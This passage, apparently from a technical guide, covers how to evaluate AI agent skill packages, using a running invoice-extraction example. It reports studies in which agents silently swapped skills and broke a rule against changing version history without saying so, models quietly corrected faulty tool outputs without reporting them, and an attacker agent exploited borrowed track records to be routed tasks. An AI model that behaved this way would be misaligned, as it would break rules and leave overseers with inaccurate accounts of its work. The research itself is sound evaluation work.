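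The ACES lift of 0.213 is not comparable with the invoice publisher's 20 points, which is a difference in success rates. An agent can't earn marks for following a skill that isn't installed, so the scoring method itself produces part of the lift. Marks for following the skill, avoiding wasted steps and showing the listed behaviours account for about 70% of the total lift. Kevin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report a lift of 0.180 for outcomes alone, calculated from the average of the accuracy and goal scores.

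Even the accuracy score depends partly on whether the agent identified the correct skill, which is one of five yes-or-no questions a model answers to assign the score. That question is worth up to 0.2, so it could account for the whole 0.143 gain in accuracy. The goal score, the closest thing to a success rate, rose from 0.472 to 0.689. That is a substantial benefit, although the tasks weren't held out, because the skills' authors supplied them.

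The average also hides large differences between harnesses. The lift was 0.361 on OpenCode, 0.290 on Claude Code, 0.126 on Codex and 0.090 on Terminus-2. The mix of skills varied somewhat between harnesses, but a fourfold range is reason enough for the department to test with its own agent.

Reading a skill's documentation can't replace these runs. For 62 of the skills, Kevin and colleagues compared the lift with two reviews of the documentation, one by fixed rules and one by a language model. Both correlations were about −0.02. With only 62 skills, they could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one strong enough to be useful.

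### Tasks made from the skill's own claims

A person choosing a skill for a new kind of work may have no past cases to test it on. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, a tool for this situation that generates the test tasks from the skill itself.

A language model reads `SKILL.md`, works out what the skill is supposed to do, and writes three scenarios. Each comes with materials and a checklist. The agent receives only the business goal, such as "enter these invoices in the table", because instructions that repeated the skill's procedure would give the no-skill agent the same help. The agent attempts each scenario once with the skill and once without it, in otherwise identical sandboxes. A model then marks both outputs against the checklist:

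gain = (items passed with the skill − items passed without it) / items on the checklist.

The researchers ran SkillAudit on 226 highly ranked public skills from 23 occupational categories. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, 643 of the 678 scenarios gave usable results. The agent passed 76.3% of checklist items without the skills and 94.6% with them, a gain of 18.3 points. On average, runs with a skill also took 13% longer and used 24% more input tokens, excluding cached tokens.

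Most of the gain came from scenarios that the agent handled badly on its own.

| Checklist items passed without the skill | Scenarios | Average gain in points |
| - | - | - |
| Under 50% | 93 | 64.8 |
| 50% to 80% | 166 | 26.9 |
| Over 80% | 384 | 3.4 |

The pattern is believable, because an agent that already passes nearly everything has little to gain. But the table exaggerates it. The researchers grouped the scenarios by the same no-skill runs they used to calculate the gain, so scenarios where the agent was merely unlucky land in the top row.

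For office administration, the category closest to invoices, the gain was 27.9 points with GPT-5.4 in Codex and 4.4 points with the same model in OpenCode. Each category has only about ten skills, so neither figure is a forecast for `invoice-extraction`.

SkillAudit also designs its scenarios around what the skill provides and the agent lacks. This is an efficient way to find out whether a skill can help at all, but ordinary requests aren't selected that way, so the average gain is more likely to be too high than too low for everyday work.

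#### Whether the tasks inherit the skill's mistakes

SkillAudit hides the skill's procedure from the agent but not from the model that writes the checklist. Suppose `invoice-extraction` contains the rule "take the figure labelled Subtotal", and an invoice shows a subtotal of €1,000, tax of €200 and a total of €1,200. The agent correctly enters €1,200 without the skill but enters €1,000 with it. A checklist based on the skill could give €1,000 as the right answer. The correct entry would then fail, the wrong one would pass, and the skill's error would be counted as lift.

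How often this happens is unknown. The researchers compared SkillAudit's security scanner with human labels but didn't do the same for the checklists. A capable model would probably notice a mistake as crude as the subtotal rule. It would be less likely to notice a wrong convention in a field it knows poorly, which is also where a recipient is most likely to depend on generated tasks.

Liu and colleagues also build tasks from skills, so they face the same risk. ACES has a variant of it. When an author has the framework refine test cases using recorded runs, it may replace the reference answer with the agent's final answer if that seems to fit the author's intent. If the agent reached that answer through a bad rule and nobody noticed, later evaluations will score the same mistake as correct.

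The skill is useful for listing the operations to test, but it is a bad source for the right answers. A model can read `SKILL.md` and propose cases, such as a scanned invoice, a credit note or a total in Swiss francs. The department should then find real invoices that match and take the answers from the books.

### Labelling the runs

The department's verifier can be a short script that compares the four entered fields with the book entries. It should accept any date format that the accounting software accepts. Before relying on it, someone should try it on entries known to be right and entries known to be wrong, including a few subtotals. After the test, a clerk can check a sample of runs from both conditions by hand, without knowing which runs had the skill.

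A model is a reasonable verifier only where a script can't verify the result, and the model needs the same checks. ACES and SkillAudit rely on model judges for their results. Kevin and colleagues note that they haven't measured how closely different judges agree on live runs, or how closely they agree with people.

Not every run will produce a clear pass or fail. If an invoice is so badly scanned that the clerk can't read it either, the run is *inconclusive*. If the checking script crashes, the result is a *verifier error*. SkillsVote uses finer labels that also give a cause: the skill, the agent, the agent's own computer, an outside service, or a lack of evidence. The cause is worth recording because a skill that fails only when a server is down needs a different remedy from one that misreads totals.

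The same retry rule needs to apply to both conditions. In their benchmark runs, Liu and colleagues repeated an attempt up to three times if the sandbox failed to start or an outside service timed out. They didn't repeat it if the verifier crashed, because they judged that such crashes are more often caused by the agent's output than by bad luck. A malformed table could well crash the department's script. The department can rerun the script on the saved output and, if it crashes again, have a clerk look at the table and assign the label.

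### How many runs to pay for

The square-root term in the interval for the publisher's counts is the standard error of the lift, which measures how much the lift varies by chance. With n runs in each condition and success rates near 50%, it is about √(2 × 0.25/n).

The department wants protection against two mistakes. If the skill does nothing, there should be at most a 5% chance of concluding that it helps. The measured lift therefore has to exceed 1.645 standard errors before it counts. If the true lift is d, there should be an 80% chance of noticing, which puts d another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. So d has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

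n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × 6.18 / d².

SkillEvolver's costs give a rough guide to the price of recomputing a result. With Claude Opus 4.6, it cost $3.92 per task to do 13 runs and write the skill. That is about 30 cents per run, including the cost of writing the skill.

| True lift in points | Runs per condition | Total runs | Cost at $0.30 a run |
| - | - | - | - |
| 20 | 77 | 154 | $46 |
| 10 | 309 | 618 | $185 |
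| 5 | 1,237 | 2,474 | $742 |

Detecting a lift half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula also gives the smallest lift that a given number of runs can reliably detect. For the publisher's 50 runs, that is about 25 points, so even an honest test of that size would miss a real 20-point lift about one time in three.

#### What pairing saves

The table treats the two conditions as independent. Comparing the results invoice by invoice can reduce the number of runs needed, because invoices that pass under both conditions, or fail under both, no longer add noise.

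Let f be the share of invoices that the skill fixes and b the share that it breaks. The lift is d = f − b, and the variance of the difference for one invoice is f + b − d². The number of invoices needed is then

n ≈ 6.18 × (f + b − d²) / d².

For a lift of 10 points, the saving depends on how many results the skill changes.

| Fixed | Broken | Invoices needed | Cost of two runs each |
| - | - | - | - |
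| 30% | 20% | 303 | $182 |
| 20% | 10% | 179 | $107 |
| 15% | 5% | 117 | $70 |

The first row is what two unrelated tests with success rates of 50% and 60% would produce, so pairing barely reduces the amount of testing needed there. In the last row, pairing reduces it by more than 60%. The department won't know f and b in advance, but a pilot on 30 invoices would give a rough idea of which row applies.

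Running an agent ten times on the same invoice shows how erratic it is on that invoice, but not how it handles other layouts, so it doesn't replace testing ten different invoices. The 947 pairs in the ACES study have a similar weakness because many come from the same skill. When Kevin and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole skills, the interval around their lift widened by about a third, to between 0.190 and 0.235.

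If the department settles on 120 invoices, it will need 240 runs. These would cost $72 and take about eleven hours one after another at the speed of SkillAudit's runs. That cost is trivial compared with the staff time needed to set up the sandbox and check the book entries. Each run could cost much more when the skill being tested is for a long programming job.

#### Runs without a label

Missing results can undo all this care. Say that five of the department's with-skill runs crash, all on scanned invoices that the agent read correctly without the skill. Among the other 115 invoices, the skill fixes 19 and breaks 7:

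lift = (19 − 7)/115 = 10.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 19.

If the department counts the five crashes as failures, the skill has broken 12 invoices:

lift = (19 − 12)/120 = 5.8 points, with an interval of about −3 to 15.

The skill looks helpful in the first calculation, but the second leaves that in doubt. The second is right here because the skill seems to have caused the crashes. Where the cause is unclear, the department should report both. Kevin and colleagues did this for the ACES results. In 40 cases they had a score without the skill but none with it, and when they counted the missing scores as failures, the lift fell from 0.215 to 0.184. Their conclusion still held, which is more reassuring than the original figure alone.

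### Where a single run can be enough

Testing the agent takes many runs because its choices vary from run to run. The Python script in `invoice-extraction` probably returns the same text every time it processes the same PDF with the same software versions. The department can check this by running the script twice and comparing hashes of the output. If the hashes match, there is no need to keep repeating the same invoice, and one wrong output is enough to prove that the script has a defect.

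Kevin and colleagues tested a public OpenClaw skill for removing secrets from agent transcripts. In a review of its files, the skill passed 11 out of 11 checks and scored 89 out of 100 for quality. They then planted a fake access key in a transcript and ran the agent once with the skill and once without it. Both runs got full marks for accuracy and for reaching the goal, because the final file was clean. But the skill's script had left the key in an intermediate file, and the agent had repaired only the final one. A verifier that checked only the finished transcript would have missed the leak however many times it ran.

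A test that finds no errors is harder to interpret than one that does. If the script handles n randomly chosen invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 2.5% for 120 invoices. The test also depends on the reference files being correct. If the department compares the script's output with files that an earlier version produced, an exact match shows only that the output has not changed, so any mistakes in the earlier files go undetected.

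### When recomputation fails

Live services often make results hard to recompute. Some skills in the ACES study needed company servers that the sandbox couldn't reach, so their scripts received network errors in both conditions. The comparison was still fair, but it measured how well those skills worked without their main function. Saved responses solve this problem for exchange rates, but a service whose answers depend on what the agent has just done, such as a booking system, has to be simulated.

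A skill that posts entries to an online accounting package needs a login, and the department shouldn't give a real one to a skill it is still testing. If the vendor offers a test account, the department can use it for the evaluation. Otherwise, the department can test only the steps before the login.

A script cannot check some outcomes. If a skill drafts payment reminders, success depends on whether the letter is firm without offending a good customer. A colleague can judge which of two versions is better without knowing which one the skill produced. That gives a usable result, but each comparison takes staff time, and another colleague may disagree.

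The model's provider can also prevent some tasks from being run. OpenAI's cybersecurity risk review blocked GPT-5.5 on four of the 89 tasks in a benchmark that Liu and colleagues used. They dropped those tasks from every GPT-5.5 condition, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves the skills untested on that kind of work.

Finally, the publisher may have used a model that the department doesn't have. SkillAudit's average gain with Codex was 24.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 18.3 for the newer GPT-5.4, which scored higher than GPT-5.1 without skills. Kevin and colleagues also saw the gain shrink when they moved to GPT-5.5. So if the department measures 8 points where the publisher claimed 20, the publisher may still have been honest and careful, because a stronger agent needs less help. Once a provider withdraws the older model, nobody can repeat the original test, and the department can measure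 only what the skill adds to its current agent.

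## Relying on a result without recomputing it

Recomputing the lift of `invoice-extraction` would cost the accounts department about $72 in model fees, plus the staff time to build a sandbox and check the books, so the department may reasonably ask whether someone else's evidence would be enough. Developers of automatic skill-writing systems disagree about this. Voyager and SKILLREVISE run each candidate skill and use the outcome to improve it. The case for running skills is strong, since Kevin and colleagues found almost no correlation between reviews of a skill's documentation and its measured lift.

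Zep, which sells memory services for agents, writes skills from records of successful runs but doesn't run the candidate skills itself. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning by Doing* that running every candidate would require a sandbox and login details for each customer's applications, which is impractical for a production service. Customers can run their own evaluations and report the results, in which case Zep holds back any skill that hasn't passed.

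That position is reasonable for a company with many customers, but it concerns who should run the evaluation. The department already has its own agent, invoices and books, so it could run one itself. Chalef and colleagues also accept that only a controlled evaluation can estimate what a skill causes. Other kinds of evidence can still answer narrower questions, sometimes with almost no effort.

### Proofs about what a skill can do

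A publisher can ship a skill with evidence that it stays within declared limits, and the recipient's software can check that evidence without trusting the publisher. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out a way to do this. The publisher lists the skill's capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a network host. If D is that list and U is the set of capabilities used in a run, the publisher has to show that

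U ⊆ D for every possible run.

The evidence bundle consists of four files. The first lists every effect the skill's scripts could have, according to a program that analyses the code without running it. The analysis is cautious, so a script that executes arbitrary text as code counts as capable of anything and fails. The second file records a check that the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's actions) refuses any tool call outside D that the model requests. The third reports a search for a sequence of tool calls that changes something without an approved entry in the log. The fourth is a signed statement that ties the other three to the exact skill and to the versions of the checking tools.

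When the agent loads the skill, the runtime repeats all the checks and compares its results with the files. If anything differs, it treats the skill as unproven. In Metere's worked example, the publisher declares that a skill for summarising web pages contacts one domain and reads a cache folder. The analysis finds that the skill's script also writes to the folder, so the publisher has to declare this or change the script.

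The formal argument has a gap. Metere defines the property to include requests that the runtime refuses, but nothing in the method stops a model from making an undeclared request. The argument supports only the weaker claim that the runtime never carries out such a request, which is the claim a recipient cares about.

The free implementation is also weaker than the theory. The theory requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but the default scanner searches the code for known text patterns and can miss code that the patterns' author didn't anticipate. The default search tries every sequence of calls. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences, which is manageable. But Metere says a typical check must cover about 100 calls, and at that length even three capabilities give 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, far too many for any computer to try. The worked example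 uses a specialised solver, Z3, for sequences of that length, and a cautious recipient would need to install something similar.

Even a perfect proof would leave some data theft possible. The agent could reveal a supplier's bank details in an ordinary message, which uses no capability. `invoice-extraction` could also put a supplier's name into its request for an exchange rate, because the publisher has declared that the skill contacts that service.

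### Why nobody can prove the 20 points this way

A checker can enforce a limit without predicting what the model will do, because the runtime blocks any request that isn't on the list. This approach doesn't work for a success rate. If the model might do anything, it might get every invoice right or every invoice wrong, so the checker can establish only that the rate is between 0% and 100%.

Doing better would require knowing which total the model will choose from a page with several. That depends on the model, the rest of its context, chance and which invoices arrive next month, and no analysis of the skill's text reveals it. An agent that refuses to open any invoice satisfies every limit on its behaviour but has a success rate of zero. Metere therefore says that the proofs don't replace empirical evaluation.

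A proof could cover a fixed part of the work, such as whether the script multiplies an amount by the exchange rate it receives. For the rest, the publisher can only sign the report. A signature on a result such as "36 of 50" shows who claimed it and that nobody has altered the claim since.

### Certificates for the agent's configuration

The publisher measured the skill with a particular model and set of tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that would let a recipient check whether an agent still has the configuration its owner approved. A certificate records the model's provider and version, and lists each tool's version, permissions and hash. Software hashes the current tool list before each sensitive action and allows the action only if the hash matches the certificate. Verification takes about 97 microseconds with the simpler of Zhou's two designs.

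In one of Zhou's examples, an agent approved for writing code and running tests gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its login credentials would normally stay valid, but under this scheme the hash no longer matches, and the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new configuration.

The hash of a tool whose source code is secret covers only the tool's public description (its name, version and interface). The company behind the exchange-rate service could rewrite its program without changing any of these, and the certificate would remain valid. Naming a model in a certificate also doesn't prove that the provider is running it. Zhou needs a separate check for that, either special hardware or a replay of recorded requests to see whether the answers agree.

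The hash also excludes the agent's memory, because Zhou treats memory as something that should change between conversations. Memory can still affect results. An agent with stored notes on how to read a supplier's invoices may do well with or without the skill, even though its certificate hasn't changed.

### Who may report a success

An established skill may have a record of real use, which bears more directly on the department's question than any proof. The record is only as reliable as the people and programs that label the outcomes. Zep therefore stores, for each run, the outcome the caller reported and the strength of the evidence for it.

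Zep treats an agent's report about its own work as weak evidence, however confidently the agent states it. A report counts as strong evidence only if it comes from a person with permission to verify outcomes, or from a tool or outside system that the customer has registered as a verifier. Zep determines the strength from the caller's identity and ignores any strength the caller claims. For an invoice, a clerk's confirmation could count as strong evidence, but the agent's "total entered correctly" could not.

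Only strongly verified successes can support a new skill. If an agent fails a task and then succeeds on a retry, the attempts count together as one piece of support, so an agent can't build up support by repeating the same task. When two verifiers disagree about a run, Zep won't use that run to admit a skill automatically.

These rules make it harder to forge a record, but an authorised verifier can be wrong. In their experiments on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office and IT tasks, Chalef and colleagues found that some official checks failed agents for following the written policy. Correcting the tasks and checks raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points, both with and without skills.

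A correct label can also lead to a bad rule. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, two versions of a music task asked for songs that the user "liked and downloaded" and "liked or downloaded". Zep's system merged what it learned into one skill and kept only one of the rules. Two of the tested agent configurations did worse on that group of tasks with the skills than without them.

### From a record to a trust value

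Zep gives each skill version a trust value based on its verified uses. Eight successes out of eight look perfect, but eight lucky runs would look the same. The trust value is therefore the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate that works reasonably well with few trials. If t is the number of trials, p the share that succeeded and z = 1.96, then

trust value = [p + z²/(2t) − z√(p(1 − p)/t + z²/(4t²))] / (1 + z²/t).

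When every trial succeeds, this reduces to t/(t + z²), so eight out of eight gives 8/11.84.

| Record | Success rate | Trust value |
| - | - | - |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.68 |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.76 |
| 36 of 50 | 72% | 0.58 |

The longer record with one failure rightly gets more trust than the short perfect one. The last row uses the invoice publisher's count with the skill.

The trust value measures how often the agent succeeds when using a skill, not how much the skill improves that rate. If the department's agent already handles 95% of invoices without help, a skill that does nothing will probably succeed about 19 times in 20 and get a trust value of about 0.76. A useful skill for difficult scans might raise the success rate on them from 30% to 60% and never reach that value. A high trust value is a reason to expect good results on similar work, but the department can't tell from it whether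 the skill is responsible for them.

Missing outcomes can also make the record look better than it is. Zep doesn't count a use when the agent abandoned the task or when nobody verified the result. If the skill makes the agent give up on scanned invoices, those uses are left out of the calculation. The department should ask how many times agents used the skill in total, and what happened in the uses Zep didn't count.

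### A good record at a different kind of task

A publisher's good record with a date-formatting skill may not justify trusting its `invoice-extraction` skill. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied the same problem for agents instead of publishers. They use "skill" to mean a kind of task, and they rate whole agents, so their results apply to skill packages only by analogy.

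Xia and Wang analysed published results for 14 agents on 168 AppWorld tasks, grouped by the main app in each. One agent was best at phone tasks, another at payments and a third at music. Choosing the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for the best single agent. This gain is small and probably an overestimate, because they chose the winners and scored them on the same results. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain on a graded score was 1.0 point, compared with 4.1 points on the original set.

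An overall rating therefore did little harm when every agent was honest. The danger came from using a record at one kind of task to fill in a missing record at another. Suppose an agent has n runs on phone tasks with average score s, and m runs on note-taking tasks with average score r. A system that gives the note-taking runs a weight of β estimates the agent's ability on phone tasks as

(ns + βmr) / (n + βm).

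If the agent has never attempted a phone task, n is 0 and the estimate is r, whatever the weight, so a single perfect note-taking run gives it a perfect estimate for phone tasks. Xia and Wang added such an agent to their analysis as an attacker. Its note-taking record was genuine, so the attack required no false claims. The system began sending it phone tasks, and the gap between the true scores of the best agent and the chosen agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1.

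A rule against borrowing any evidence for an agent with no direct record on the task stopped the attack, while lower weights and limits on the number of borrowed runs didn't help. Xia and Wang acknowledge that an attacker can still get round the rule with some effort. With a weight of 0.1, an agent with 24 perfect note-taking runs and one failed phone task would get an estimate of 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. That might not beat a good agent, but it is far too high for one that has failed its only relevant attempt. For the invoice skill, the department should ask for verified results on invoices and treat the publisher's other successes as a reason to look further.

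### Checking a sample of the records

If the publisher supplies saved outputs and the matching invoices, a clerk can relabel a random sample. If 5% of the labels in a large set are false, the chance that a random sample of n records includes none of them is 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59 this is 4.8%, so a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one false label.

Zhou uses the same reasoning for replayed requests. If n checks all pass, and the recipient accepts a probability α of being fooled, the share ε that would fail is at most

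ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05 and n = 59, the limit is just under 5%, so a sample with no errors doesn't show that the whole set is correct. If the clerk finds one false label among the 59, the true share of false labels could be anything from almost zero to about 9%, and checking more labels would be sensible.

The department has to choose the records itself, and the publisher should send a hash of the complete log beforehand so that the publisher can't change the log after seeing which records the clerk wants. Sampling saves little work with a set as small as the publisher's. If 5 of its 100 records were false, the clerk would have to check 45 of them for a 95% chance of finding one, so checking all 100 is probably easier than dealing with disputes about the sample.

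Relabelling tests only whether the labels match the outputs. It can't reveal that the publisher chose easy invoices or left out bad runs.

Rerunning an old task is a different check, and it is harder to interpret because the result can change even under identical conditions. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) compared two identical runs on 948 questions, with the temperature set to zero. The two runs were either both correct or both incorrect in 99.0% of cases for Mistral Large 3, but in only 92.1% for gpt-oss-20b.

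At those rates, rerunning 59 honestly recorded attempts would produce about one mismatch using Mistral Large 3 and four or five using gpt-oss-20b, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that a record is false. Zhou allows for this by having each agent declare how much its answers normally vary, but that range differed by a factor of 5.8 across nine models. A wider range makes it easier for a dishonest publisher to pass off a false result as normal variation.

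### Whether the agent checked its own work

A log may also contain reassuring labels about how the agent worked, such as "verified the result". Adeniji and colleagues tested whether such labels are reliable. They gave eight models arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls, without warning the models. The researchers knew the right values, so they could compare the calculator's output, the value the model used next and the automatic labels.

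Models often corrected the calculator silently. If it returned 5 for 2 × 3, for example, a model might carry on with 6 without repeating the call or mentioning the error. Among the faults where the researchers could tell what the model had done, it made a silent correction in 10% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. The verification label missed these corrections because it counted only repeated calls. It also counted calculations that a model repeated only because it was stuck in a loop.

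When one of the researchers reviewed a selection of runs, the verification label matched the researcher's judgement in 67 of 81 cases. Most of the runs contained no verification, so a label that was always "no" would also have matched in most cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.29. Two other people who reviewed runs without seeing the labels agreed with each other no better.

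The models behaved differently when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. In a chemistry task, they had to look up the energies of molecules, and the lookup tool sometimes returned a wrong value. Five models used the wrong value in 681 (97%) of the 702 cases that the researchers could classify. They repeated a faulty lookup in 2 of 718 cases. When the first lookup was wrong, accuracy fell to 2–4%.

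The five models used the same calculator's wrong results in 10.8% of decidable cases on the word problems and in 63.1% on chemistry. The size of the increase is uncertain because the numbers and the errors also differed between the tasks. But the direction is plausible, since an error in a long decimal is easier to miss than one in 2 × 3 = 5.

An invoice agent faces both situations. It can add up the line items and notice a wrong total, but it can't recompute an exchange rate. If the publisher tested only invoices in euros, a log full of successful corrections would be little evidence of how the agent handles a bad rate. The department can use the researchers' method and have the sandbox return an obviously wrong rate for a few invoices. If the agent enters the converted amounts without comment, the department needs a separate check on rates.

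Failure labels also need checking. On the chemistry questions with all tools working, gpt-oss-20b seemed to score 52%. Many of its failures occurred because a server returned the model's tool requests as plain text, so the tools never ran. The model scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. If such a fault affects more runs without the skill than with it, part of the recorded improvement may be due to the server.

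### Scores from marketplaces

A marketplace could spare users from recomputing results by testing skills itself and publishing what it finds. For *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected listings from four marketplaces up to June 2026. ClawHub supplied security results, SkillHub and SkillNet supplied their own evaluations, and the data collected from SkillsMP were descriptive metadata. A score on one site may therefore be unrelated to a score on another.

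Cao and colleagues also examined the text of 11,497 software-engineering skills and found that 73.7% described a way to verify results, while only about half included examples. An instruction such as "run the tests before finishing" may well improve the work, but it doesn't show that anybody has run the skill and measured the outcome.

Before using a marketplace's score, the department should find out whether the platform ran the skill or only read it. If the platform ran it, the useful details are the tasks, the verifier, the model and the success rate without the skill. A score reported without that success rate has the same weakness as Zep's trust value. The marketplace may also have an interest in making its catalogue look good.

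### Whether the result carries over to another agent

Even an honest, independent score applies only to the model and harness that the tester used. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that most existing tests either pair each model with its own maker's harness or try several models in one harness. When two scores differ, the reader often can't tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference.

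Dong and colleagues' benchmark will run 11 models in each of four harnesses. Each combination will attempt the tasks with no skill, with a skill a person selected, and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. The difference between the last two will measure how much of a skill's benefit the agent loses by failing to find it. They will also repeat every test with the agent's memory switched on, since an agent that remembers an earlier success may no longer need the skill.

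The design is good, but Dong and colleagues published it while the evaluation was still in progress, so there are no results yet. The full plan has 3,168 runs, with three repeats each, but covers only four scientific tasks, such as identifying a crystal from X-ray data. Four tasks are too few to predict how well a skill for office work will perform. One of the harnesses also comes from BraneMatrix, the corresponding author's employer.

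Zep's experiments offer some evidence about changing the model. Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt the tasks in three benchmarks, wrote skills from its verified successes, and gave the skills to three cheaper models. The table gives the gains with each model at its lowest reasoning setting. These are the vendor's own figures, and the models were tested on the same tasks the skills came from.

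| Benchmark | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| - | - | - | - |
| τ³-bench (bank customer service) | 8.5 points | 9.8 points | 8.8 points |
| AppWorld | 18.8 points | 6.8 points | 4.5 points |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 10.2 points | 11.4 points | 8.5 points |

All the gains are positive, as they were at every other setting tested. They vary most on AppWorld, where GPT-6 Luna gained four times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the same skills. Much of that difference comes from the models' unaided success rates, which were 68.5% for Luna and 92.7% for DeepSeek. The skills removed almost the same share of failures in all three results, at about 60%, 57% and 62%.

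This suggests a rough way to adjust a published lift. The invoice publisher's agent failed 24 tasks without the skill and 14 with it, so the skill removed 42% of the failures. If the department's agent already gets 90% of its invoices right, removing 42% of the remaining failures would add about 4 points, not 20. A gain that small may not justify maintaining the skill, and by the earlier calculation, detecting it reliably could take thousands of runs.

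The adjustment is only a first guess. Chalef and colleagues also tested the same model on unseen household tasks from ALFWorld, where it was given either a general example or one that matched the type of task. Skills removed 57% of the failures with the general example but only 32% with the matching one. The failures that remain with a better example may be ones that the skill doesn't address.

The gap between Codex and OpenCode in the SkillAudit tests suggests that changing the harness may matter as much as changing the model. So a published result from a different harness is a reason to try a skill, but the department can't use it to predict how much the skill will help.

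### What each substitute proves

| Substitute | What it can establish | Whom or what one must trust |
| - | - | - |
| Evidence bundle | The skill's actions stay within its declared capabilities | The analysis tools, and the runtime that repeats the checks and blocks other actions |
| Capability-bound certificate | The agent's listed tools and permissions match an approved configuration | The issuer, and the operators of services whose code is secret |
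| Verified record with a trust value | A cautious estimate of past success, but not of lift | The verifiers, and whoever authorised them |
| Record at another kind of task | Success at that kind of task | The verifiers, and the assumption that the tasks are alike |
| Relabelling a random sample | An upper limit on the share of false labels | The publisher's choice of tasks and runs |
| Label that the agent checked its work | Something in the log resembled a check | The program that assigned the label |
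| Marketplace score | Whatever the marketplace tested, which may be only security | The marketplace's methods and motives |
| Measured lift with another agent | The skill helped that agent on those tasks | The evaluator, and the assumption that the agents are alike |

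## Admitting a skill to a working library

The accounts department has tested `invoice-extraction` mainly for its effect on invoice entry. In daily use, the agent will have about a dozen other skills installed, and a new one can change how it uses the rest. Suppose one of these is `payment-checks`, which the department wrote to make the agent hold any invoice on which a supplier's bank details have changed, a possible sign of fraud. Both skills apply when a clerk asks the agent to enter an invoice, but the agent might open only `invoice-extraction`, enter the right total and never look at the bank details. A verifier that compares totals would label the run a success.

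### How one skill displaces another

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Claude Code in *One Skill Too Many*. They estimated from 20,947 public repositories that nearly one in four installed skills does the same job as another skill installed alongside it. They ran 312 pairs of same-job skills on three models, checking whether the agent finished the task and whether it met the requirements that only the original skill contained.

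Adding a skill that does the same job as an existing one cut use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. Task completion did not drop, but the share of requirements found only in the original that agents met fell by 5.6 points. In one run, the original skill prohibited changes to a project's version history, but the agent opened the other skill, committed its work to the history and finished the task without naming the skill it had used. When agents used the substitute, they named it in their final reply in only 0.9% of runs, so a user would rarely notice the switch. `payment-checks` and `invoice-extraction` only partly overlap, so the effect on them may be smaller.

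An agent can also read a skill and fail to follow it. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, wrote 16 pairs of skills, each pair for the same job, and put both files directly in the model's context. Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was alone, but only 61% to 62% when the other skill was also present. Most of the rules they failed to follow did not conflict with any other rule. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed every rule found only in one skill and none of those found only in the other.

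The main cause of these takeovers was the worked example in each file, which showed an output that followed only that file's rules. When both files ended with an example that followed both sets of rules, takeovers fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs. Telling the model which skill had priority did not make it follow the neglected rules. A single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5 worked best, with all seven models following 96% to 99% of the compatible rules. The department could merge its two skills this way, but the merged file would be a new skill that needs its own tests.

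If the department wants the agent to choose one skill over a competing one every time, it can use a hook, a small program that runs before each of the agent's actions. When Yan and colleagues used a hook to block the first attempt to open the competing skill, the model switched to the original in 96% of cases.

The size of the library also matters. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports that agents loaded no skill in 9.2% of runs when only relevant skills were available, 13.0% when 10 irrelevant skills were added, and 50.8% when 1,000 were added. Loading every skill in full does not solve this problem. In *EconSkills* (2026), a study of agents that look up economic data on live websites, the agent succeeded on 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 11.4% with all 50 skills loaded, and 28.3% with five skills retrieved for each task.

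### Three levels of contamination

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, a study from Tencent, define three ways in which added skills can lower an agent's success rate. Their agents write skills from their own past runs. If M is the set of skills already in use and R(M) is the agent's success rate with them on held-out tasks, the gain from adding a set A is

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M).

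| Level | Condition | Invoice example |
| - | - | - |
| Individual | g({a}) < 0 | A skill makes the agent enter subtotals as totals |
| Combinatorial | g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0 | Two skills each convert foreign amounts to euros, so the agent converts them twice |
| Systemic | Success rises until the library reaches some size k*, then falls | The agent has so many skills that it overlooks or confuses them |

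Testing skills one at a time can't reveal combinatorial contamination, because each skill passes on its own. Systemic contamination can build up from the other two kinds. It can also spread when the agent writes new skills with the old ones in its context, since a new skill may repeat a mistake from an old one.

Shang and colleagues define the first two levels for each task separately, so a skill can contaminate one task and help with ten others. Their admission method averages over all tasks, so it would accept that skill. This would be a poor trade for the department if the contaminated task was spotting changed bank details.

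### The Verifier-as-Gatekeeper method

Shang and colleagues' method, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, sorts skills into three tiers. Every new skill starts as *Cold*, which means that the system stores it but the agent can't see it. To become *Warm*, it must pass three checks:

1. A program checks that the metadata has all the required fields, with the right type of value in each.
2. The agent attempts the held-out tasks with the existing skills, then again with the new skill added. The new skill passes if the success rate is no lower.
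3. A language model reads the skill once, looking for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

A skill can pass the second check with a tie because the measurement is noisy and a skill that adds nothing alone may still be useful with others.

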